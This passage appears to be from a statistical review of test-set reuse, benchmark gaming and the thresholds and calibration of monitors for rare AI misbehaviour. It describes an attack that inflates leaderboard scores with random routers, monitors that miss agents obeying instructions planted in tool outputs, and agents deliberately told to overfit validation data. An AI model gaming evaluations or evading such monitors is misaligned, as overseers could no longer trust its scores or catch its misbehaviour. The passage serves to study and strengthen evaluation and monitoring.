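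Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the longest possible run of such records, each by a given margin. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, it is about eleven. If users may weight the criteria however they like, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Every record requires the leaderboard to release a score, which reveals a little information about the particular items in the set.

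Their main theorem gives the size of test set needed at a fixed accuracy and confidence:

- for any fixed number of criteria, it grows as log k;
- once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, it grows as √k.

Protecting a leaderboard against adaptive use gets exponentially harder as the number of criteria grows, until it is as hard as giving an accurate answer to every adaptive question. The Ladder was meant to avoid that requirement.

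The proof uses a leaderboard to answer adaptive questions about the hidden items. An analyst with k such questions prepares k artificial models whose strengths differ so much that each is the best under its own weighting, then shifts each model's scores very slightly by the answer to one question. When the analyst requests a model's weighting, the leaderboard must report that model's score, and the analyst subtracts the part they already knew to get the answer. A leaderboard that worked with fewer than about √k items would therefore answer k adaptive questions with that few items, which is impossible in the worst case.

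The √k penalty remains if users fix all their weightings beforehand, and even if the leaderboard names only the winner and publishes no scores, because an analyst can recover a hidden number through a series of "which of these two is better?" comparisons. Limiting the weightings can reduce the penalty. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, it reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which records a model only if it is a clear improvement under at least one permitted weighting and adds noise to what it publishes. It comes close to the best possible rate, but it cannot remove the penalty for having many criteria.

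The theorem does not specify its constants, so it cannot be used to determine whether ten sub-scores are too many for a set of 200 items. In a simulation with 2,000 items, 36 criteria and 4,096 submissions, the changing weightings revealed how each of the analyst's random predictors had done by chance. The resulting error was more than four times that of a leaderboard with a single score.

### The attack on four language-model benchmarks

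Allouah and Duchi then ran a version of the coin-flip attack on archived results from four public language model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, LiveBench, HELM Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They split each benchmark into a small part for planning the attack, a reused part for computing leaderboard scores and a held-out part for checking the result.

The attacker picks two real models that tend to fail on different questions and builds thousands of random routers. A router is a rule that sends each question to one model or the other, so it doesn't improve either model. The attacker submits all the routers, keeps the promising ones among those the leaderboard reveals, and builds a final router that sends each question to the model that most of the kept routers sent it to.

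The attacker faced one of two leaderboards. One published an average score only when it was a new record. The other published a router's scores on all tasks, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. Both revealed much less than most real leaderboards do. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across 250 runs, of the largest difference during a run between the best published average and the best average on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that beats all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

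| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap: task scores | Score gap: average only | False winners: task scores | False winners: average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

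The attacker submitted 2,048 models to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any run. On HELM Capabilities, the routers built from task scores had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. In a typical run, the leaderboard with task scores revealed about 13,000 of the random routers. The one with averages revealed almost none, because hardly any random mixture beat the best real model, so the attacker had nothing to vote with. The attack also needs the scores of both underlying models. On all four benchmarks, false winners under task scores were exactly as common as runs in which the leaderboard had revealed those scores, so the attack seems to have failed only when it lacked them.

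The false-winner rates depend partly on how close the chosen models already were to the top. On LiveBench and Open LLM, one of the two chosen models was the best real model in the pool, and the Open LLM pool had only seven models, so a slightly inflated score was enough to take first place. That may be why even the leaderboard with averages did badly there. The score gaps don't depend on rank, and they were larger with task scores on every benchmark. LiveBench, with 204 reused questions, is closest in size to a typical safety set, and it had a gap of more than 7 points even when the attacker saw only record averages.

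Requiring a clear margin, as the original Ladder does, reduced the problem but did not remove it. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a point, 67 percent of runs with task scores still produced a false winner, compared with 8 percent of runs with averages. Very large margins also kept out real improvements, and the published scores became less accurate again.

The attacker deliberately exploited chance by submitting thousands of meaningless models and combining them in the most damaging way. Allouah and Duchi explicitly leave open how often ordinary development runs into the weakness. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check whether the gains persist on fresh items. Still, the attack makes the Ladder explanation somewhat less reassuring. If reuse has done little harm because developers mostly responded to clear records on one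 score, the same may not hold for developers who watch many scores.

### Safety reports with many sub-scores

Safety results usually consist of many sub-scores, such as those for the 17 benchmarks on Gray Swan's tracker. A developer's internal report may also split refusals by topic, language and conversation length. Anyone who has all the sub-scores can compute any weighted average of them, so publishing them reveals at least as much as the leaderboards in the theorem do.

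Even without any adaptation, sub-scores multiply the number of estimates. A developer who tests 50 candidates and records 20 sub-scores for each has 1,000 estimates. If each sub-score is computed from its own 200 items, the margin that covers all of them is 16 points, as in the table for 1,000 models. If the whole set has only 200 items and each sub-score uses ten of them, the margin is 73 points and the sub-scores support almost no claim. They may still be useful for finding faults. A cluster of failures in one language is a good reason to look closer, but after the developer has fixed the problem, the same ten items are poor evidence that the fix works in general.

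The developer adapts to the test set by reading the sub-scores, improving the model where it scored worst, testing again, and reporting whichever combination of sub-scores looks best for the released model. Choosing the combination in advance would restore much of the Ladder's protection for the headline number, provided that the developer doesn't use the sub-scores to guide development. Few developers would accept that condition, since they run safety tests largely to learn what to fix. The practical solution is to follow the usual split and use validation data for fixes and test data for the claim.

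A test set can be reused a few times and remain valid if each use reveals little about its data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit for AI agents that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score better on a fixed benchmark. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) likewise treats a language model's search loop as the adaptive analyst, meaning one that chooses each new test based on earlier results. Such a loop can query a test set hundreds of times without a person noticing.

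REUSE, a method from Sun and colleagues, compares each proposed change with the current system item by item and tells the agent only whether it accepted a change and, if so, which one. It requires enough evidence to cover every sequence of verdicts that could have occurred. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest. The evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 items. All the changes REUSE accepted were real improvements, whereas up to 20.7 percent of those accepted by other methods were not. The final programs were about as good as those the other methods produced.

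On a small set, the same rule soon becomes too strict to meet. Suppose there are eight proposals per round, the total risk of ever accepting a false improvement is 5 percent, and half of that risk goes to the accept-or-reject test. In the first round, a change passes if it succeeds on 11 items that the current system fails and fails none that the current system passes. By round 100, after five accepted changes, it needs 69 such items, still with no losses. On a 200-item set, that is a gain of more than 34 percentage points, which a system that already passes most items cannot achieve. A developer who wants to keep making changes at that stage needs fresh items, or a sequestered test set that an independent holder keeps for the final score.

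## What theory says about thresholds, calibration and rare misbehaviour

A detector can have a high AUROC on fresh items and still be useless in practice. A detector for rare misbehaviour needs a threshold that very few harmless cases exceed, but AUROC covers the whole range of scores and depends only slightly on how the detector performs at thresholds that high.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad cases when few false alarms are allowed. Hypothetical detector A scores 84 percent of bad cases above every harmless case and ranks the other 16 percent randomly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92, and it can catch 84 percent of bad cases with no false alarms. Hypothetical detector B scores every bad case above 92 percent of harmless cases but below the remaining 8 percent. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but it catches nothing until the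 threshold is low enough to flag 8 percent of harmless cases.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real monitor that behaved like detector B. It uses a model's activations (the model's internal numbers as it runs) to predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The test was small. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and missing all 38 is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to 7.6 percent. Monitors in two other settings, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, caught 64 and 72 percent of their targets at the same intended false-alarm rate.

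*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds to call AUROC misleading when bad cases are rare, because measuring how well a model ranks cases has a different purpose from measuring the consequences of its errors. Critics of AUROC often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead, where precision is the share of alarms that are true. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC isn't generally better for rare events and can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. Whichever area a study reports, a safety claim about a detector also needs the detector's sensitivity at a false positive rate that users can tolerate.

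### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour. On average, a million transcripts give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

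Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, a precision of 0.94 percent. In general, with π for the base rate,

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Raising sensitivity to 100 percent would increase precision to only 0.99 percent. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects network intrusions. His example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 0.001 percent for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 0.1 percent, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be true, and Axelsson expects the person on duty would soon ignore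 them.

A detector with a precision below 1 percent can still be useful. In the example above, a flagged transcript is 94 times as likely to contain misbehaviour as one picked at random. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flagged transcripts, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 190 alarms would remain and 47 percent of them would be true. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two detectors will often flag the same harmless transcripts.

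Very low alarm rates are possible in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor examined tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's work) in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. Its false positive rate at that severity was therefore at most about 0.01 percent. Its sensitivity is much less certain. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees can't report misbehaviour they didn't notice.

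Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of bad cases than real use does, which inflates precision. In one experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 runs were failures and precision was 97 to 99 percent. If only 1 percent of runs were failures, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 5 to 13 percent.

A detector's precision also depends on which harmless cases it is used on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2 percent, 7.6 percent of its alerts would be true. When they changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, the share of true alerts ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. This implies that the false positive rate at the same threshold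 varied more than threefold, so a single published rate may not hold for another company's users.

### Setting a threshold from a few harmless examples

A developer usually sets the threshold by running the detector on harmless transcripts. Suppose there are 100 of them and the developer sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. A new harmless transcript from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest and raising a false alarm. The expected false positive rate is therefore about 1 percent.

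The rate for this particular threshold may be quite different. It exceeds f only if none of the 100 examples came from the top fraction f of harmless scores, so the calculation is the same as for a clean score in 100 trials. The chance that the true rate exceeds 1 percent is 37 percent, and the 95 percent upper bound is again 2.95 percent. A review team that plans for 10,000 false alarms per million transcripts should therefore be prepared for nearly 30,000.

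A common approach is to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5 percent of the examples raise an alarm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this 1,000 times with about 500 harmless examples each. The true false positive rate was above 5 percent about half the time. Their alternative is to move the threshold up until the chance of exceeding the limit is itself small. If the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding a limit α, the smallest workable number of harmless examples is

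n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), rounded up

| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless examples needed | False alarms per million harmless transcripts at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

The detector in the base-rate example needed a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent for half of its alarms to be true, so its developer would need about 30,000 independent harmless transcripts to certify the threshold. At these minimum sizes, the threshold must be set at the highest score, and one odd harmless transcript can push it so high that the detector misses most misbehaviour. A larger set allows a lower threshold. For a 1 percent limit, 1,000 transcripts let the developer use the fifth-highest score.

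Conformal prediction, a popular family of methods for setting such cutoffs, controls the error rate on average over all the example sets that the developer might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this average guarantee is of limited help to someone who has one small set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) advises using about 1,000 examples, which typically keeps the actual error rate between 8 and 12 percent when the intended rate is 10 percent. That advice doesn't carry over to rare alarms, because with 1,000 examples and an intended rate of 0.1 percent, the standard deviation of the actual rate is about as large as the intended rate.

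Experiments show a similar spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) randomly split the same data 20 times into 200 items for setting a threshold and 800 for checking it. Each threshold was meant to give a 5 percent false positive rate, but the measured rates ranged from 2.4 to 8.6 percent.

More examples don't help if they come from a different source than the prompts a detector will face in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. One detector's thresholds were set to give a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the model. Thresholds set on 200 real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the size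 of the set did not explain the higher rate.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. Gao calculates that if a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise at least one false alarm on 40 percent of harmless tasks. With 20 checks the figure is 64 percent. It would be closer to 5 percent if the checks were strongly correlated, so the rate per check alone doesn't determine the rate per task.

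Coarse scores can limit how low a detector's false positive rate can go. Language models used as detectors often give a whole number, such as a suspicion score from 1 to 10. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if 2 percent of harmless transcripts get a 10, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 2 percent. That is at least 20,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts, however many examples the developer collects.

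### Measuring calibration

Some detectors give a probability of misbehaviour, which reviewers can use to decide what to read first. Those probabilities can be badly wrong even when the AUROC is high. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to check them.

Calibration in the large compares the average predicted probability with the overall share of bad cases. The grader in the refusal test would fail this check, because its average predicted probability of harm was 1 percent when 4 percent of responses were harmful.

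The calibration slope measures whether the probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. It uses odds, which are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9. The analyst fits this equation to the test results:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

Here b is the slope, and a well-calibrated detector has a slope of 1. (To check calibration in the large, the analyst can fix b at 1 and estimate the intercept a, which should then be 0.) A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, a prediction of 99 percent corresponds to a true probability of about 91 percent, and a prediction of 1 percent to about 9 percent. Someone who skips every transcript with a prediction below 2 percent would then miss far more misbehaviour than the predictions imply.

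The calibration curve plots the observed share of bad cases against the predicted probability. A perfect curve follows the diagonal, so 10 percent of the transcripts with a prediction of 10 percent are bad, and likewise for every other value. The curve can reveal problems that the intercept and slope miss. Van Calster and colleagues note that it can be some way off the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

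### Why overfitting makes probabilities extreme

Suppose a developer trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on 20 deceptive and 20 harmless transcripts. Each transcript has thousands of activations, and some will differ between the two groups by chance. The probe gives weight to these differences because they help classify the training transcripts. Once the probe can separate all 40 transcripts, standard logistic regression can always improve the fit by making the weights larger, which moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

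The chance differences do not recur in new transcripts, but the large weights remain. The probe therefore gives extreme probabilities and is wrong more often than those probabilities imply, so its calibration slope on new data is below 1. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising large weights or using fewer inputs. Van Calster and colleagues warn that penalties do not remove the uncertainty of a small dataset, and consider it reasonable in some cases not to build a model.

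A small evaluation set makes this hard to see in detail. If a developer sorts 100 transcripts into ten groups by predicted probability, each group has about ten transcripts. If a group has an average prediction of 30 percent and three of its ten transcripts are bad, the prediction matches the observed rate, but the exact interval for three in ten is, as before, 7 to 65 percent. With ten intervals this wide, almost any calibration curve would fit the data.

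Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, but say researchers still need to work out how this minimum depends on the base rate. For smaller sets, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. A set with 50 deceptive and 150 harmless transcripts falls below both minimums. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts in real use were deceptive, a random sample would need about two million transcripts to include 200 deceptive ones.

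### Adjusting a probability to a new base rate

A detector trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts will give probabilities that are much too high in real use. If the old and new base rates are known, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If a transcript has a 0.9 probability of being bad at a base rate of 50 percent, its odds of being bad are 9. When the base rate drops to 1 in 1,000, the base-rate odds drop from 1 to 1/999. The transcript's odds become 9/999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9 percent. To be more likely bad than harmless at the new base rate, a transcript would need an original probability above 0.999.

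Small errors near the top of the scale become important when the base rate is low. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that changing the base rate does not change the size of an error in the log-odds, but can increase or reduce the error in the probability. Suppose the detector gives a transcript a probability of 0.999 when the correct figure is 0.99. On a balanced test set, the error is less than one percentage point. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the adjusted probability is 50 percent when it should be 9 percent. A developer would need hundreds of transcripts with scores that high to notice the difference.

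The adjustment assumes that only the proportions of bad and harmless cases have changed, and that the distribution of scores within each class has not. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from changes in the cases themselves. The precision formula depends on the same assumption when it combines error rates from a test with a base rate from real use. The assumption fails if real users' harmless prompts look more suspicious than curated ones, as in the jailbreak study. It also fails if deception in real use is subtler than the deception researchers wrote for the test, or if a new model version misbehaves in a different way.

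The new base rate is often unknown too. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is one of several works on estimating it from unlabelled cases. A simple method starts from the share of transcripts that raise an alarm:

base rate = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

When misbehaviour is rare, the formula's estimate is extremely sensitive to error in the false positive rate. With the figures from the base-rate example, the alarm rate is 1.0094 percent and the formula correctly returns 1 in 10,000. If the developer believes the false positive rate is 0.9 percent when it is really 1 percent, the estimate is nearly twelve times the true rate. A threshold set from 100 harmless examples leaves the false positive rate uncertain by much more than that 0.1 percentage point.

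### Recalibration with the data at hand

Developers can correct a detector for real use in several ways. Van Calster and colleagues suggest adjusting the intercept first and refitting the whole model only if the new sample is relatively large.

| Method | What it corrects | Data it needs from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate adjustment | Changed proportions of bad and harmless cases | A reliable base rate, no labelled cases |
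| New threshold | The false positive rate, but not the probabilities | Harmless cases, at least 299 for a 1% limit |
| New intercept | Probabilities that are all too high or too low | A labelled sample with at least a few bad cases |
| New intercept and slope | Probabilities that are also too extreme or too cautious | Labelled cases of both classes across the range of scores |
| Flexible curve | More complicated distortions | At least as many cases as it takes to measure a curve, so probably 200 of each class |
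| Full refit | The ranking as well as the probabilities | The largest labelled sample |

Resetting the threshold is often the easiest option, because ordinary traffic can be used as a substitute for harmless examples. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, the bad ones barely affect a threshold that flags 1 percent of traffic, but they strongly affect one that flags 0.01 percent, because they could account for most of the highest scores.

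Correcting the intercept requires estimating only one number, but the number of bad cases limits the precision of the estimate. The variance formula in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* implies that ten bad cases determine the correction to the odds to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction at best. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding ten bad cases requires labelling a random sample of about 100,000 transcripts. Labelling only the transcripts that the detector flagged is far less work, but it gives no information about the misbehaviour that the detector missed.

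## Replications and experiments on test-set reuse

Image-recognition researchers spent almost a decade tuning their models on two fixed collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the worst case that theory allows, this much reuse would have made scores on these collections mostly meaningless. Researchers have measured the effect of reuse by building new test sets and, more recently, by deliberately tuning thousands of models on test data. They found mostly small effects, but their test sets were larger than most safety test sets.

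### New photographs for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10's makers had used. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images according to the original instructions, and paid online workers did the same for ImageNet. The team then tested models published over a decade on both the old and new images.

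| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

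Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. An earlier version of the experiment, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4 to 10 points.

If overfitting had caused the drops, the newer models should have suffered most, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from. An extra point of accuracy on the old images would then have been worth less than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite:

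CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is a form of dataset shift. To see how easily that can happen, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr photographs, changing only how many of the paid workers had to agree that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set for the images with the most agreement, and 11.8 points lower for the set that most closely matched the original agreement rates. This one choice in data cleaning moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though all the images were correctly labelled.

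The slopes do not rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that if reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, the models would have kept their order and newer models would still have looked better. Detecting such inflation would take new images drawn in exactly the same way as the old ones, and they had no such images.

Kaggle competitions come closer to that ideal because their final rankings use hidden data that played no part in the public leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in more than one hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel,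 though with considerable variance. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed six competitions and found it somewhat surprising that contestants did not substantially overfit to validation data they had used many times. One possible reason is that contestants could tell they were overfitting when their public score fell.

Overfitting sometimes occurs in these competitions. In one that used Higgs boson data, a team was first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. The private set revealed the overfitting, but a developer with only the reused set would have reported the first-place score.

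### Why the damage was small

One possible explanation is the Ladder one, that researchers respond mainly to clear new records. Another is that the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. The figure would have been 62 percent if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently.

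Similarity between models limits overfitting by selection, which depends on chance differences between their scores. The agreement figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. If a developer picks the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.0 standard errors on average, where a standard error is the typical chance error in a score on a set of that size. With a correlation of 0.6, the excess falls to about 1.3 standard errors.

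Mania and colleagues prove that similarity between models also allows more reuse. By the usual calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, on 50,000 images and have a 95 percent probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number of models about fourfold. If the number of models stays the same, similarity narrows the margin of error by only about 5 percent, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. A stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent, raises the number to 100 million. ImageNet models fit this assumption only roughly. All 66 models in the study classified the same 28 percent of images correctly and the same 5 percent incorrectly.

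Mania and colleagues expect several explanations to work together, including one from Feldman and colleagues (2019) about the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so learning that a guess was wrong rules out only one of them. With two classes, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and the coin-flip attack on Kaggle depended on this. A detector that labels transcripts deceptive or harmless also has two classes, so it lacks the protection that many classes provide.

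### 36,000 models tuned with and without the test set

Replications have trouble separating overfitting from dataset shift. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the effect of reuse directly. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each update to the model. The textbook method is to choose them on validation data, but many developers use the data on which they report results. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, keeps whichever version of the model scores best on that data.

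In each run, Fregonara and colleagues randomly split a dataset into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, then compared their test scores. The difference is the inflation from tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

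| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average inflation, by model design | Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points | 48% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
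| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 26% |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the variation between runs. The five exceptions were all on small language tasks, and the largest inflation was 1.25 times the run-to-run standard deviation. When there was no inflation, the same model had nearly always won on both the validation and the test data, which is more likely when one setting is clearly better than the others.

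Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed when they tuned every design on test data instead of validation data. The order stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, and their accuracies had differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points. The best design was the same on all five. This stability depends on tuning every design the same way. On MRPC, the DeBERTa design beats the RoBERTa design under either method, but RoBERTa tuned on test data (87.1 percent) beats DeBERTa tuned on validation data (86.2 percent).

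Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be free to tune on test data as long as they admit it. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but the comparison with run-to-run noise is less reassuring for an absolute score. Noise averages out over many runs because it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but inflation from tuning always raises the score, so it does not average out.

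The noise is also larger on smaller test sets. At 84 percent accuracy, a score on 750 items has a standard error of 1.3 points from chance alone, which is about the run-to-run variation on MRPC. The same calculation roughly reproduces the variation on CIFAR-10 and CoLA. Inflation on a small set can therefore be large and still stay below the noise.

The experiment tested a mild form of reuse. It chose each set of hyperparameters at random, so test scores affected only the final choice of model. Fregonara and colleagues say that manual tuning or automated methods that learn from earlier results could cause more inflation. The experiment also measured one search at a time, whereas many groups may reuse a public benchmark for years. When the researchers allowed 100 models per run for one MNIST-1D design and used larger test sets, the share of runs without inflation barely changed.

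### Strategies that fit into a short message

An AI agent that reads each score and decides what to try next is much more adaptive than a random search. Bertran and colleagues gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and training a small language model. They hypothesized that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which would limit how much information about the validation data the strategies can contain.

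The theory extends the formula for models fixed in advance. Suppose one agent develops a model using validation scores, then sends a short message to a fresh agent, which has only the message and the training data. Each possible message leads to one model, so at most M models could result, where M is the number of possible messages, however many scores the first agent saw. The formula therefore applies with M in place of k, the number of models. A shorter message means a smaller M and so a narrower margin.

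Bertran and colleagues tried this with 32-token messages. The first agent worked through up to several hundred versions of its model, and the researchers tested a message for each of the 41 versions that set a new record across the eight tasks. In 38 cases, the fresh agent's model scored within 5 percent of the original or beat it. Fresh agents given an empty message did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information. For the language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight tokens, too few to include details such as the batch size.

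These results are better evidence than the bound. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives a 32-token message a margin of about 20 points with 5,000 validation items and 98 points with 200. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when most would make no sense as instructions.

Restricting what the agent learned gave a tighter bound. In a version of the Ladder, the agent received one bit after each test, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous record. On all eight tasks, its performance on held-out data matched or slightly exceeded that of agents that saw exact scores, so an agent apparently needs little more than a yes or no to find a good strategy.

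With at most 50 tests and seven records, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh record, which is few enough to count. On a 5,000-item set, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first record to 4.7 at the seventh. On a 200-item set, all the margins are five times as wide. The last column below uses a sharper formula from the same paper, which suits rare failures better.

| Record | Possible histories | Margin, 5,000 items | Margin, 200 items | Upper bound on failure rate if the record is 0 failures in 200 |
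|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points | 2.8% |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 19.7 points | 7.4% |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 23.5 points | 10.5% |

A clean score on 200 items that the developer uses only once gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent. If the clean score comes as the seventh record, the guarantee is seven times weaker. Even that requires the developer to fix both limits in advance and see nothing but the yes-or-no answers. (A version of the Ladder that publishes scores has its own trouble with small sets: *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting.)

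### Agents told to win at all costs

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They let the agents read the validation items and labels, and told them that their only objective was to maximise the validation score. On five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 items to 200, and on two of those five they added wrong labels that would reward memorisation.

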